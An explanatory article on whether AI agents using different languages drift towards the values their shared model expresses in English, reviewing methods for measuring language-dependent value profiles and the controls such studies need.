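# Value Drift in Conversations Between AI Agents Using Different Languages

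## The question and the terms needed to answer it

In the study of AI agents, value drift is a change in the values an agent expresses during an interaction. A language model can weigh the same considerations differently depending on the language it uses. When agents using different languages talk to one another, some or all of them may drift, and the group may end up closer to the values the model expresses in one of those languages, which is usually suspected to be English.

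In a hypothetical case, a brother and sister disagree about the care of their widowed father. The brother wants their father to move in with his family, while the sister wants him to stay in his own flat with a paid carer. The brother uses an AI assistant in Arabic, and the sister uses one in English. Both assistants run on the same model, and the siblings ask them to agree on one piece of advice. The Arabic draft puts family duty and keeping the peace first, while the English draft begins with the father's own wishes and the risks of each arrangement. After exchanging a dozen messages, the assistants return a joint recommendation that reads much like the English draft.

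English values did not necessarily prevail. The siblings may have described the dispute differently, in which case the drafts would have differed in any language. The assistant working in Arabic might have reached the same recommendation after a dozen messages with another assistant working in Arabic. A second run might have ended near the Arabic draft. The case is invented, but its starting point is realistic. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* found that the company's model Claude leaned towards warmth and deference in Arabic and towards rigor and caution in English.

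### Agents and the languages they work in

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next, then train it further, partly on people's judgements of its answers, until it works as an assistant. The prompt is everything the model reads before it answers, including instructions, documents and the conversation so far. An agent is a language model with a role, a memory and the ability to exchange messages or take actions. The model it runs on is its backbone model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that social scientists have taken an interest in such agents because they communicate in ordinary language, draw on rich background knowledge and can take on different personas, whereas agents in older simulations had only basic perception and reasoning.

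A persona is an identity that the prompt assigns, such as a nationality, an age or an occupation. A country label is a statement in the prompt of the country a user or agent comes from. Both are separate from language. For example, a developer can tell an agent, in English, that it is a retired teacher from Cairo, or can have an agent work in Arabic with no persona.

A persona also does not fix the values that an agent expresses. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, built 1,200 personas from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's values, and used three models to run about 4,000 conversations among them on 15 topics. The agents' expressed values already deviated systematically from their assigned profiles. Removing demographic details from the personas helped with some models but did not change the general pattern. Researchers therefore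 have to measure an agent's starting values rather than infer them from its persona.

The siblings' two assistants share a backbone model, so their stored parameters are identical. Their answers can differ only because of the text each one reads and the randomness in how a model picks its words. A message from the assistant working in English becomes part of the text that the assistant working in Arabic reads before its next answer, and some of it may go into memory for later. One assistant can therefore influence the other without any retraining, and deleting the messages and memories removes that influence.

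Agents come to work in different languages in several ways. In the simplest, as with the siblings, each agent serves its own user in that user's language. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) points out that agents must now interpret instructions, retrieve information and act across several languages, although making them reliable in even one language is still an open research problem.

Agents that use different languages sometimes communicate through a translation system. Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026), in *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, set up a strategy game with seven players, all running on the same backbone model. Four players used only English, and the other three used only German, French or Arabic, depending on the run. A separate model translated messages between the groups. The players' average welfare scores stayed fairly stable, but coordination varied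 more, tending to get worse with Arabic and French and to improve with German. In 46 detected cases the translation turned "disarmament" into its opposite, and runs with more of these errors tended to have more conflicts between players. The experiment did not measure values, but it shows how translation can mislead studies that do. An agent can appear to have changed its position when the translation model changed the meaning of its message.

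AI agents also have their own social platforms, such as Moltbook, which launched in January 2026. People may watch, but only agents may post. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents on the platform. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) sorted 122,438 posts from its first days by language: 88.8% were in English, 4.2% in Chinese, 1.0% in French and 0.6% in Korean. An agent that posts in Korean on such a platform would read mostly English text. The amount of English could then shift the agent towards English-language values, regardless of how training had shaped the model's values.

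### Value profiles and how researchers measure them

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) defines a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a model's response to a subjective question. If a user complains that a job does not suit them, suggesting ways to reshape the role expresses "personal agency", while suggesting that they use the time to learn new skills expresses "professional growth". The researchers identify values from observable responses and make no claim about the model's intrinsic properties. They found 3,307 distinct values in about 308,000 subjective conversations, and many depended on the task. For instance, "healthy boundaries" was disproportionately common when people asked for relationship advice.

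A value profile is a model's pattern of answers or behaviour on questions about what matters, measured under stated conditions. The definition includes the conditions because the values a model expresses can vary with the topic, as in the finding on healthy boundaries. A profile taken from relationship advice in Arabic would differ from one taken from technical advice in English even if language made no difference. For the siblings' assistants, a simple profile might be the share of a hundred similar disputes in which each assistant puts the family's wishes above those of the parent concerned. A value profile cannot settle whether the model "really" holds the values it expresses, but a difference between its Arabic and English advice would be a practical problem for the brother and sister either way.

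Most of the instruments come from research on people. The World Values Survey has run since 1981 and has covered almost 120 societies in seven waves. It uses representative national samples and a standard questionnaire on topics including family, religion, work, gender equality and politics. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) combines 353 questions from it with 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys to make GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions with the answers that people in each country gave.

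The set comes with a way to compare a model with a population. For each question, the researchers record the probability that the model gives to each answer option, and the share of people in a country who chose that option. They then calculate

similarity = average over all questions of [1 − JSD(model's answers, country's answers)]

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie. It is zero when they are identical. The distance can be large. When the question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it. The same arithmetic can compare a model's answers in one language with its answers in another, which makes it useful for drift.

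Two instruments from psychology are also common. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz sorts personal values into ten broad types, including tradition, security, benevolence and self-direction. Schwartz (2022) argues that the trade-off among competing values guides attitudes and behaviour. The siblings' dispute fits this account well, as a trade-off between tradition and self-direction. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how much weight a person gives to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Researchers also use moral dilemmas, which force a choice between two duties or two harms, such as whether to break a promise to a friend to protect a stranger.

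None of these surveys was made for language models, and Durmus and colleagues caution that their validity is limited when the respondent is a model. A model might choose "disagree" on a survey question about obedience to parents and still advise a user to obey theirs. For the siblings' case, the advice would be better evidence than a questionnaire.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

The statement that English values prevail when agents talk combines three claims. The first is that the same backbone model, on the same task, has different value profiles in different languages. This difference has to exceed the same-language baseline, which is how much a model's answers differ between repeated runs in one language. The second is that agents drift, meaning that an agent's value profile changes over an interaction by more than it varies when the same test is repeated. The third is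 that this drift is towards the profile of one particular language.

Convergence means that the distance between agents' value profiles shrinks, whatever point they move to. Agents can therefore converge without one language having more influence than the others.

Some invented scores show how one claim can be true without another. A score of 0 means the advice follows only the father's own wishes, and 10 means it follows only family duty. Suppose that repeated runs differ by less than half a point.

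| Arabic-language agent, before → after | English-language agent, before → after | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 7 → 7 | 3 → 3 | The profiles differ by language, but there is no drift |
| 7 → 5 | 3 → 5 | Drift and convergence, with neither language favoured |
| 7 → 9 | 3 → 9 | Drift and convergence, at a point beyond both starting profiles |
| 7 → 4 | 3 → 3 | Drift and convergence, towards the English profile |
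| 5 → 8 | 5 → 8 | Drift with no difference between languages to begin with |

*Multilingual Agent-Based World Modeling for Social Science* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation with a result close to convergence beyond both starting profiles. South Korean agents moved past the Brazilian and Peruvian agents whose posts they had been reading.

A fall from 7 to 4 in the agent working in Arabic would not by itself show that English had caused it. Two agents that both work in Arabic might also fall from 7 to 4 when they discuss the same dispute, because long discussion makes this model's advice more cautious about family duty. A study therefore needs a single-language control group, in which all the agents hold the same conversation in one language. Only movement beyond what happens in that group can count as the effect of the other language.

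Different kinds of study therefore support different claims. Tests of one model in several languages can measure differences between languages, but not drift. Experiments in which all the agents use English can show that conversation changes value profiles, but they cannot show a pull towards English. To show that pull, researchers need both the controls and groups that mix languages.

### Why English might dominate, and why it might not

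Training data may give English an advantage in these conversations. A model that has learned mostly from English may produce fuller arguments in English, and an agent working in another language may give way to them. Developers rarely publish the language mix of their training text, so *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) estimates it by having each model generate 100,000 random sequences of text and identifying the language of each one. English made up 92.3% of the output of Llama 3.1, 74.9% for Gemma 3 and 73.4% for Qwen 3, compared with 43.0% of a sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The estimated ranking of languages agreed well with the true figures for Llama 2, the model for which they were available.

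Safety training is also concentrated in English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that safety research centres on English. The gap between English and other languages was growing, and it affected even languages with plenty of available text. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a count in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were exclusively in English.

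Datasets that include other languages can still cover some of them poorly. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) reports an audit of such datasets, which found a Hausa portion that fell below its makers' own threshold for translation quality, although the Swahili portion from the same process passed easily. If developers have instilled the values they want more firmly in English than in other languages, the agent working in English may hold its position while its partner changes.

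All of this is hypothesis, because the figures describe what the models were trained on, not what happens in a conversation. Safety data also deals mostly with harmful requests, so more of it may not make an agent firmer about the care of an elderly father. Training an assistant to be helpful might even make it more accommodating in English, the language of most of that training.

Which language is strong may also depend on the backbone model. Takase and Honda estimate that Chinese makes up 22.8% of Qwen 3's training text, and that Japanese makes up 36.4% of the training text for LLM-jp-3, a Japanese model. A group of agents running on Qwen might drift towards Chinese-language values, or towards neither Chinese-language nor English-language values.

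Finally, English may influence a model's values before any conversation begins. When Durmus and colleagues put their questions to a model in Russian, its answers stayed closer to those of people in the United States, Canada and some European countries than to those of Russians. They tested a single model in 2023, trained mostly on English, so the result is weak evidence about current models. But where a model behaves like this, its profiles in Russian and English may already be so similar that conversation can barely bring them closer. An experiment that measured only drift would then show little or none, and would not detect the dominance of English.

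## Measuring the values a model expresses in each language

To tell whether a conversation has brought two agents' value profiles closer together, researchers need to know how far apart the profiles were at the start. The distance they find depends partly on how they measure it. A model may give the same answer in every language when it picks from a list, but noticeably different answers when it writes freely. Researchers use four main methods, and each would measure something different about the siblings' assistants.

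| Method | What a researcher would do in the siblings' case | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice survey | Ask in Arabic and in English whether adult children have a duty to care for a sick parent | An answer such as "agree" in each language |
| Numerical rating | Ask for a score from 0 to 100 for the importance of family duty | An average score in each language |
| Comparison with a population | Set the model's answers beside those of people who took the same survey in Arabic or English | A distance between the model and each group of people |
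| Real conversations | Collect many exchanges about ageing parents and label the values in each reply | How often each value appears in each language |

### Multiple-choice surveys

With survey questions, researchers can change the language and keep everything else the same, and professional translations of the large surveys already exist. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) used such translations to test whether a model behaves like a polyglot, who holds the same opinions in every language, or like a multitude of people who each speak one language and have their own opinions.

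The researchers took their questions from the European Values Study, a survey similar to the World Values Survey, and asked them in eight European languages. Each question had five possible answers, most of them running from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The researchers also varied details that should make no difference. They put the five answers in all 120 possible orders, marked them with letters or numbers, and ended the prompt in three slightly different ways. Across the eight languages, this made 5,760 versions of each question.

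The researchers gave 10 questions to more than 30 open models, whose parameters anyone can download, and then gave another 14 questions to the seven models with the most stable answers. Even these seven were not very stable. The most stable, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, gave its most common answer to an average of 59% of the versions of a question, compared with 20% for random choice. The figure rose to 77% when the researchers merged "strongly agree" with "agree" and "strongly disagree" with "disagree". Researchers who ask each question only once in each language could easily mistake this instability for an effect of language.

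To separate the two, Labat and colleagues calculated how much easier it becomes to predict a model's answer once the language is known:

information from language = H(answers) − H(answers, given the language)

Here H is entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable the answers are. With three possible answers, it runs from 0, when the model always gives the same one, to about 1.58, when all three are equally common. If a model always agreed in Czech and always disagreed in French, knowing the language would remove the full one bit of uncertainty about its answer. If it gave each answer equally often in both languages, knowing the language would remove none.

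Averaged over the 24 questions, language provided between 0.19 and 0.35 bits of information about a model's answer, depending on the model. The order of the answer options provided about as much, but there were 120 orders and only eight languages. After a correction for that difference, language was more informative about the answer than any other detail the researchers varied.

The averages hide large differences between questions. In every language, all seven models mostly rejected the idea that employers should prefer men to women. They also agreed in every language that same-sex couples make equally good parents and that taxes should go towards preventing pollution, with one neutral exception on each question. Language mattered most for questions about work and family. It supplied 0.56 bits of information about the models' answers on whether people need a job to develop their talents,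 and 0.43 bits on whether children have a duty to care for ailing parents.

The question about parents is close to the siblings' dispute, and the models' answers to it differed widely. Llama-3.1-70B's most common answer was agreement in all eight languages. Qwen2.5-72B's was agreement in five, neutral in two and disagreement in one, and the small Llama-3.1-8B's was agreement in three and disagreement in five. Whether two assistants start from different positions on this question may therefore depend as much on their backbone model as on their languages.

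Labat and colleagues suggest that training against harmful answers may have fixed the models' positions on discrimination and the environment in every language, but not on work or family duty. They did not test this explanation. The models they studied are also at least one generation older than current models.

### Numerical ratings

A rating can pick up changes that a survey answer would miss. An agent whose support for family duty falls from 80 to 65 out of 100 might still choose "agree".

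In March 2026 an independent tester asked four models to score a set of sensitive topics from 0 to 100 according to how important and positive they are for society. The models were Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini. The tester prompted them in four languages and averaged 20 scores for each combination of model, language and topic. When prompted in Arabic, the models generally gave lower scores to homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and higher scores to religion, including both Islam and Christianity. Their scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech changed comparatively little. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 both gave homosexuality relatively high scores when prompted in Chinese.

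The two larger models varied more between languages. The average standard deviation across languages was 6.9 points for Opus 4.6 and 6.0 for GPT-5.4, compared with 4.2 for each of the smaller models. With so few models and topics, the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

A small spread can be misleading. Sonnet 4.6 scored nearly everything between about 60 and 70, so it looked consistent across languages partly because it hardly distinguished between topics. In Hindi it refused all 20 times, which left no Hindi profile to compare with the others. Such refusals are missing data for a study of values, and the missing answers may be the ones that would have differed most.

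The question was also ambiguous, because a topic can be important for society without being positive. A model that gave more weight to "important" in one language and "positive" in another would produce different scores from the same opinion. Ratings are most useful when the question covers only one thing and researchers report the spread of repeated answers as well as the average.

### Free writing

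People rarely ask an assistant to choose a number or a letter. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write short passages instead, in 16 languages and on 14 topics including immigration, gender and climate change. For each topic in each language, every model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request. The researchers turned every passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish that model's passages in favour from those against, and used it to place the neutral passages on a line between the two.

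If a model's neutral passages lie closer to its arguments for environmental policies in Greek than in English, then what it writes as neutral depends on the language. The method needs no outside definition of left and right, because the model's own arguments define both ends of the line. But those ends can also differ between languages. If a model argued less forcefully in Greek, its line in Greek would be different, and its neutral passages could fall at a different point on it even if their content were the same.

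Prompt wording had by far the largest effect on the scores. Differences between passages with the same model, language and topic, but differently worded prompts, made up 88% of the variation. The other 12% was linked to language, topic or model. Language accounted for 62% of that 12%, about five times as much as the choice of model.

The effect of language depended mostly on the topic, with very little general lean in one direction. Language by itself explained 1.0% of all the variation, while combinations of language and topic explained 6.4%. Two languages that were far apart on one topic could be close together, or in the opposite order, on another. A model's English profile is therefore a set of positions on separate topics, and an agent that drifted towards it could become more favourable to one policy and less favourable to another.

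The pattern was similar across models. Amayuelas and colleagues could predict each model's profile fairly well from the average of the other ten, with a mean correlation of 0.61. However, all 11 models received the same phrases, which Claude Opus 4.7 had translated from English. A second model gave 88.9% of the translations its highest score for equivalence, but a slight slant in the rest would have influenced every model in the same way.

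Broader measures tend to show less difference between languages. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026), a smaller counterpart to *Clash of Languages*, compares responses in English and Chinese on the psychologist Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions, such as the acceptance of unequal power. GPT's and DeepSeek's responses each differed significantly between the languages on two dimensions, but most comparisons showed no significant difference. If the effect of language reverses from topic to topic, averaging scores over many topics will partly cancel it out.

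### Real conversations

In July 2026, Anthropic published a study of the responses Claude's users actually receive, which experiments with set prompts cannot show. It used 309,815 anonymised conversations in which people gave the model a subjective task. The sample drew equally on three models, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and on the 20 languages most used on Claude.ai, with about 5,000 conversations for each pair of model and language. All the conversations came from two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*.

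The researchers reduced the 3,307 values found in *Values in the Wild* to 339 by manually grouping those with similar meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read every conversation and marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in the replies. It also recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

The researchers used these records to adjust for differences in what people asked. For example, if Hindi speakers asked Claude for comfort more often than Russian speakers did, its Hindi replies would be warmer on average even if it responded to the same request in the same way in both languages. The adjustment removes the part of each difference between languages that the task, the topic and the user's own values can predict.

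Finally, the researchers looked for values that tended to appear together. Replies labelled "warm" were often also labelled "encouraging", and less often "rigorous". A statistical technique condensed these patterns into four axes:

| Axis | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference–Caution | Accommodating what the user wants | Guarding against risk and harm |
| Warmth–Rigor | Encouragement and care for the person | Accuracy and precision |
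| Depth–Brevity | Explaining at length | Doing only what the user asked |
| Candor–Execution | Being open about uncertainty | Giving a polished, confident result |

Together the four axes capture 15% of the variation between conversations that remained after the adjustment, so two languages with the same position on all four could still differ in other ways. The Decoder reports that only the first two axes behave like true opposites, since one conversation could show both depth and brevity, or both candor and execution.

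Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, where it used polite language and humour and affirmed people's ideas and work. It leaned most towards rigor in English and Russian, where it was more inclined to challenge assumptions, correct details and ask for evidence. It was most deferential in Arabic, most cautious in English, most candid in Dutch and most focused on execution in Indonesian. The Warmth–Rigor and Candor–Execution axes varied most between languages. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality.

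These are differences between averages, and conversations within any one group vary far more. The largest difference among the three models was Opus 4.7's lean towards caution, at 0.24 standard deviations from the average of all conversations. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 59% of its conversations would fall on the cautious side of that average, compared with 50% for a model with no lean. Anthropic calculated the language profiles in the same way, so the warmth of Claude's Hindi is a tendency over thousands of replies and a poor guide to any single one.

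The labels are the weakest part of the method. A labelling model that detects warmth more readily in Hindi than in Russian would label Hindi replies as warm more often, even if the replies in both languages were equally warm. Human reviewers in the earlier study by Huang and colleagues found the extracted values accurate 98.8% of the time, but high overall accuracy does not guarantee equal accuracy across 20 languages. For the new study, Anthropic had 800 conversations translated into eight languages to see whether the labels changed, but it still does not rule out some bias.

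Such a bias can be large in other models. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's accuracy at judging values in text differed by 26 percentage points between its best and worst languages when it received only definitions of the task. Claude Opus 4.6's gap was less than 12 points. Detailed scoring instructions tended to narrow the gaps, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's remained above 10 points.

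The adjustment also cannot account for every difference between users. People who write to Claude in Arabic and in Dutch differ in age, occupation and location, and some of those differences affect the replies without appearing in the recorded task, topic or values. The study is therefore better at describing the replies that users of each language receive than at isolating the effect of the language. Its axes also leave out some of what matters to the siblings. They would show that the Arabic draft was warmer, but not whether it put family duty above the father's wishes. A researcher would have to label those two values directly to find that out.

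### Why answers can vary without matching the speakers

The journalist Kelsey Piper found little sign that each language brings out the values of its speakers in a model's answers. For *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, published in the magazine The Argument, Piper (2025) put 15 questions based on the World Values Survey to ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Human translators prepared the questions in French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, and each model answered three times in each language, including English.

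The answers were broadly liberal and secular throughout. In all six languages, the models strongly disagreed that a son's education should come before a daughter's. When a user wrote that her husband had hit her, every model in every language told her it was not her fault. The models did not always answer when asked about equal treatment for people who dress or identify as the opposite sex, but when they did, they typically strongly agreed with it. Only 12% of people in the survey strongly agreed.

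Answers to open-ended questions varied more, but not always in ways that cultural differences would predict. Asked in Chinese which qualities children should learn, ChatGPT put good manners first and included hard work, while in English it began with tolerance and respect. DeepSeek consistently chose tolerance and respect when asked in Chinese, which makes Chinese values a less likely explanation for ChatGPT's answer. When asked in Chinese about attending a protest, DeepSeek discouraged the user from going, but ChatGPT did not. Piper concluded that much of the apparent cultural difference is random variation.

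These results conflict with the other studies less than they first seem to. Several of Piper's questions concern discrimination and violence, and the models Labat and colleagues tested also gave stable answers on discrimination. Three repeats can reveal a reversal of opinion, but not a slight difference in warmth that takes thousands of conversations to detect. Piper also noticed that Claude sometimes reasoned in English before replying in another language, which could make its answers more alike across languages.

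The remaining question is whether the differences that do exist bring a model closer to the people who speak the language. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, measured this directly with 101 questions from the World Values Survey in seven languages. They took each model's answer in English as the starting point and calculated

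alignment = distance(English answer, people) − distance(answer in another language, people)

where "people" are the respondents who took the survey in that other language. A positive result means that changing the language brought the model closer to them. Suppose that a model's English answer is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that Hindi-speaking respondents average 0.7. A Hindi answer of 0.5 and one of 0.3 differ equally from the English answer, but only the first is closer to the respondents.

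| Model | Average change from the English answer | Distance from people, English answer | Distance from people, answer in their language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 | 0.337 | 0.341 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 | 0.309 | 0.319 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 | 0.359 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 | 0.311 | 0.345 |

All four models changed their answers when the language changed. Gemini's answers moved slightly closer to the respondents' and the other three models' moved slightly further away. Judging by the number of answers collected, each model apparently answered each question once in each setting, so some of the change may be ordinary variation between runs. That would not alter the main result that language alone brought the models' answers little or no closer to those of the people who speak it.

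When Wedgwood and colleagues asked the models to predict how a person from a named country would answer, GPT-5.4's answers moved 0.073 closer to the survey results and Gemini's moved 0.075 closer. The models had information about those populations that a question in the local language did not bring out. By varying language and country separately, researchers can examine more closely how naming a country differs from using its language.

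This is partly because a language is a poor guide to a population. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to rate 13 actions, such as cheating on taxes, divorce and euthanasia, from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). They used the original wording of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, asked each question ten times in each language and averaged the results. For countries with several languages, they weighted the answers by the share of interviews in each language, so Switzerland's profile was 70% German, 25% French and 5% Italian.

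This method assigns the model's Arabic profile to Egypt, Iraq and Morocco, and its Spanish profile to Argentina and Mexico. Because the three Arabic-speaking populations disagree with one another, no single set of answers can match them all. The text a model learns from also doesn't represent a language's speakers proportionally, since some of it is translated and some societies have put far more of their writing online than others.

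Vicario and colleagues found that the model's answers did vary considerably between languages, but they matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. The overall effect was to bring Western and non-Western countries closer together than their populations are. This depended heavily on the subject:

| Subject | What the model's answers looked like |
|---|---|
| Bribery, tax cheating and similar offences | Near-universal condemnation, stricter than people in most countries |
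| Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex | Clustered around the views typical of Western countries in every language |
| The death penalty, suicide and prostitution | More accepting than people outside Western countries, with mixed results within them |
| Political violence | More accepting than people generally are, and more varied between countries |

The paper appears inconsistent about the model's answers on homosexuality and the other personal questions. One passage calls the model more restrictive than people outside the West, but the discussion implies that it is more accepting, since it describes answers drawn towards those of more accepting Western populations. The researchers chose GPT-4o-mini because so many people had used models of its generation. It is old by current standards, but its results for political violence are a useful warning about any model.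 Its answers varied more between countries than public opinion does, and this greater variety made them a worse match for public opinion.

Some of a model's positions may not match those of any population. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, compared Claude Sonnet's answers to 55 survey questions with data from 90 countries, asking the questions both directly and as requests for advice. Pourdavood found that on most questions, Claude's position was outside the range of the countries' averages. In these cases, changing the language could shift the answer but still leave it outside that range.

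How closely a model appears to match a population can also depend on how the model generates its answers. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared four small models with survey data using several methods. One measure was the average squared difference between answers, which is 0.009 between the United States and Britain and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. A Mistral model that reasoned before answering scored 0.022 against the United States when it chose words with some randomness, and 0.188 when it always chose the most likely next word. The same model could therefore appear about as close to the United States as another Western country, or further from it than Germany is from Iran.

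A model can come close to people's average answer on each question and still miss how their answers are related. For example, people who want religion to have a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický compared these relationships across all pairs of questions and found that the Mistral model with the closest average was further from Americans in its pattern of answers (1.62) than any two of the national populations were from each other (0.64 to 0.95).

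For agents in conversation, "English-language values" should therefore mean the values a particular model expresses in English, not those of people in Britain or the United States. If the siblings' Arabic-language assistant drifts towards its English-language partner, it is moving towards the values the same model expresses in English. A separate measurement is needed to tell whether it also moves towards or away from the beliefs of any group of people.

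## Checking that language causes the difference

A model's Arabic and English profiles can differ for reasons other than language. The model may answer the same question differently each time. The Arabic question may not mean quite the same as the English one. The model may refuse more often in one language, or take Arabic as a sign that the user lives in Egypt. An automated judge may score Arabic answers more generously. Any of these could create a gap between the siblings' assistants before they exchange a message.

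### Variation between runs

The same-language baseline is easiest to understand in a study of actions, because researchers can compare actions across languages without translating them. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) gave eight models the same tasks in up to 41 languages. The tasks included answering questions about a passage and choosing the likelier cause of an event. A model could search, calculate, translate, summarise or finish. Each of the 2.38 million attempts produced a list of steps, such as "translate, search, finish". A model's action policy is the way it turns a task into a list of steps.

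If a model translates first in Hindi but not in English, language may have nothing to do with it, since two English attempts might differ in the same way. The researchers therefore ran each task twice in every language and changed only the random seed, a number that sets the model's random choices. They then calculated two averages:

within-language agreement = average similarity between run 1 and run 2 in the same language

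cross-language agreement = average similarity between run 1 in one language and run 2 in another

Similarity is twice the number of matching steps, divided by the total number of steps in both lists. For example, "translate, search, finish" and "search, finish" have two matching steps and five steps in total, so their similarity is (2 × 2)/5 = 0.8.

Random variation lowers both averages, because both compare separate runs. Only the second average also includes a change of language, so the difference between them is the effect of language:

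effect of language = within-language agreement − cross-language agreement

With moderate randomness, the four models in the main comparison had an average agreement of 0.703 within a language and 0.601 across languages, a difference of 0.102. Two runs in the same language disagreed about three quarters as much as two runs in different languages, so a researcher with only the cross-language figure might have wrongly attributed all of the disagreement to language.

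The researchers then made the models always choose the most likely next word. Within-language agreement rose to 0.837, while cross-language agreement barely changed, at 0.606. The difference between the two more than doubled, so random variation had been obscuring the effect of language.

A model that rarely repeats its own steps in one language can show only a small difference when the language changes. To compare models fairly, Mukherjee and colleagues divided cross-language agreement by within-language agreement. Without random word choice, this ratio was 73% for Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B and 71% for Sarvam-M and Llama-4-Maverick. Their finding that the models kept 71–73% of their action policy when the language changed refers to this ratio, not to the share of tasks on which the models took the same steps. With moderate randomness, the ratio ranged from 79% to 92%.

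These percentages also include agreement by chance. With only five tools and short lists, even the steps for two unrelated tasks had an average similarity of about 0.56. Subtracting that from both averages leaves about 0.05 across languages and 0.28 within the same language. By this stricter measure, the models kept only 15–18% of their action policy.

The models in the study named the tools they would use, but no tool ran. Results for smaller models were less uniform. The study did not measure values, although the same subtraction works for survey answers or advice.

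For values, the baseline should include differently worded questions as well as exact repeats. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, asked ten models each survey question 12 times under nearly identical conditions, and on average 87% of the answers matched the most common one. The models look stable by this measure, but in the free-writing experiment by Amayuelas and colleagues, differently worded prompts accounted for most of the variation, even without random word choice. A translation also changes the wording, so researchers who only repeat the exact question about the father's care may mistake an ordinary effect of wording for an effect of Arabic.

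### Questions that change in translation

An official translation can change a question's meaning. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn used the World Values Survey's own translations and found that some were not equivalent. The English version of one question asks whether "having casual sex" is justifiable. The German version refers to frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic version to sex outside marriage. A model's answers to the three versions could therefore differ even if its values were the same in all three languages.

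Native speakers can catch such problems by comparing the versions, and so can a translator who translates each version back into English without seeing the original. Neither check removes the effect of one translator's choice of words. Amayuelas and colleagues gave every model the same translated phrases, and they acknowledge that they would need a second, independent translation to separate the effect of language from that of wording. If the siblings' assistants differ with both translations, the wording of either one is less likely to be the cause.

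Simpler errors can also distort a comparison between languages. When Mukherjee and colleagues prepared their tasks, they found that matching one public dataset by row number paired the right questions only 51% of the time, which would have made languages look more different than they were. They also found that 515 of the 2,200 tasks in their own set were still untranslated, which would have made languages look more alike. They corrected both errors before running the models.

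The order of the answer options can also create a false difference. If the Arabic scale starts with "strongly agree" and the English one with "strongly disagree", a model that tends to pick the first option will appear to change its opinion between languages. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn checked that their scales ran in the same order in every language, but a matching order would not help if the model picked the first option more often in Arabic than in English. Shuffling the options in each language, as Labat and colleagues did, deals with both problems.

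### Refusals and other missing answers

A value profile describes only the answers a model gives, and models do not answer equally often in every language. In Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's study, the average share of usable answers ranged from 88% in Russian to 97% in Japanese. Individual models varied much more; GPT-4, now an old model, gave a usable answer 91% of the time in English but only 36% of the time in Farsi. Its English and Farsi averages are therefore based on quite different sets of answers.

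The questions about national pride and whether abortion is justifiable had the fewest usable answers. Researchers can limit the problem by comparing only questions that a model answered in both languages and reporting how many it left unanswered in each.

Amayuelas and colleagues found 790 refusals among about 74,000 passages and repeated their analysis in two ways. First, they left out a model's results for any language and topic combination where that model had refused. Then they left out the combination for all 11 models if any of them had refused. Language remained the largest influence both times, so the refusals did not explain the result.

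Usable answers can also mix a human's point of view with an AI's. When Bulté and Rigouts Terryn asked how important leisure time was, GPT-4 sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", explaining that an AI does not need leisure. If a model answered as an AI more often in one language, it would seem to have different values in that language. The researchers therefore asked for a human point of view in the prompts they used to compare values.

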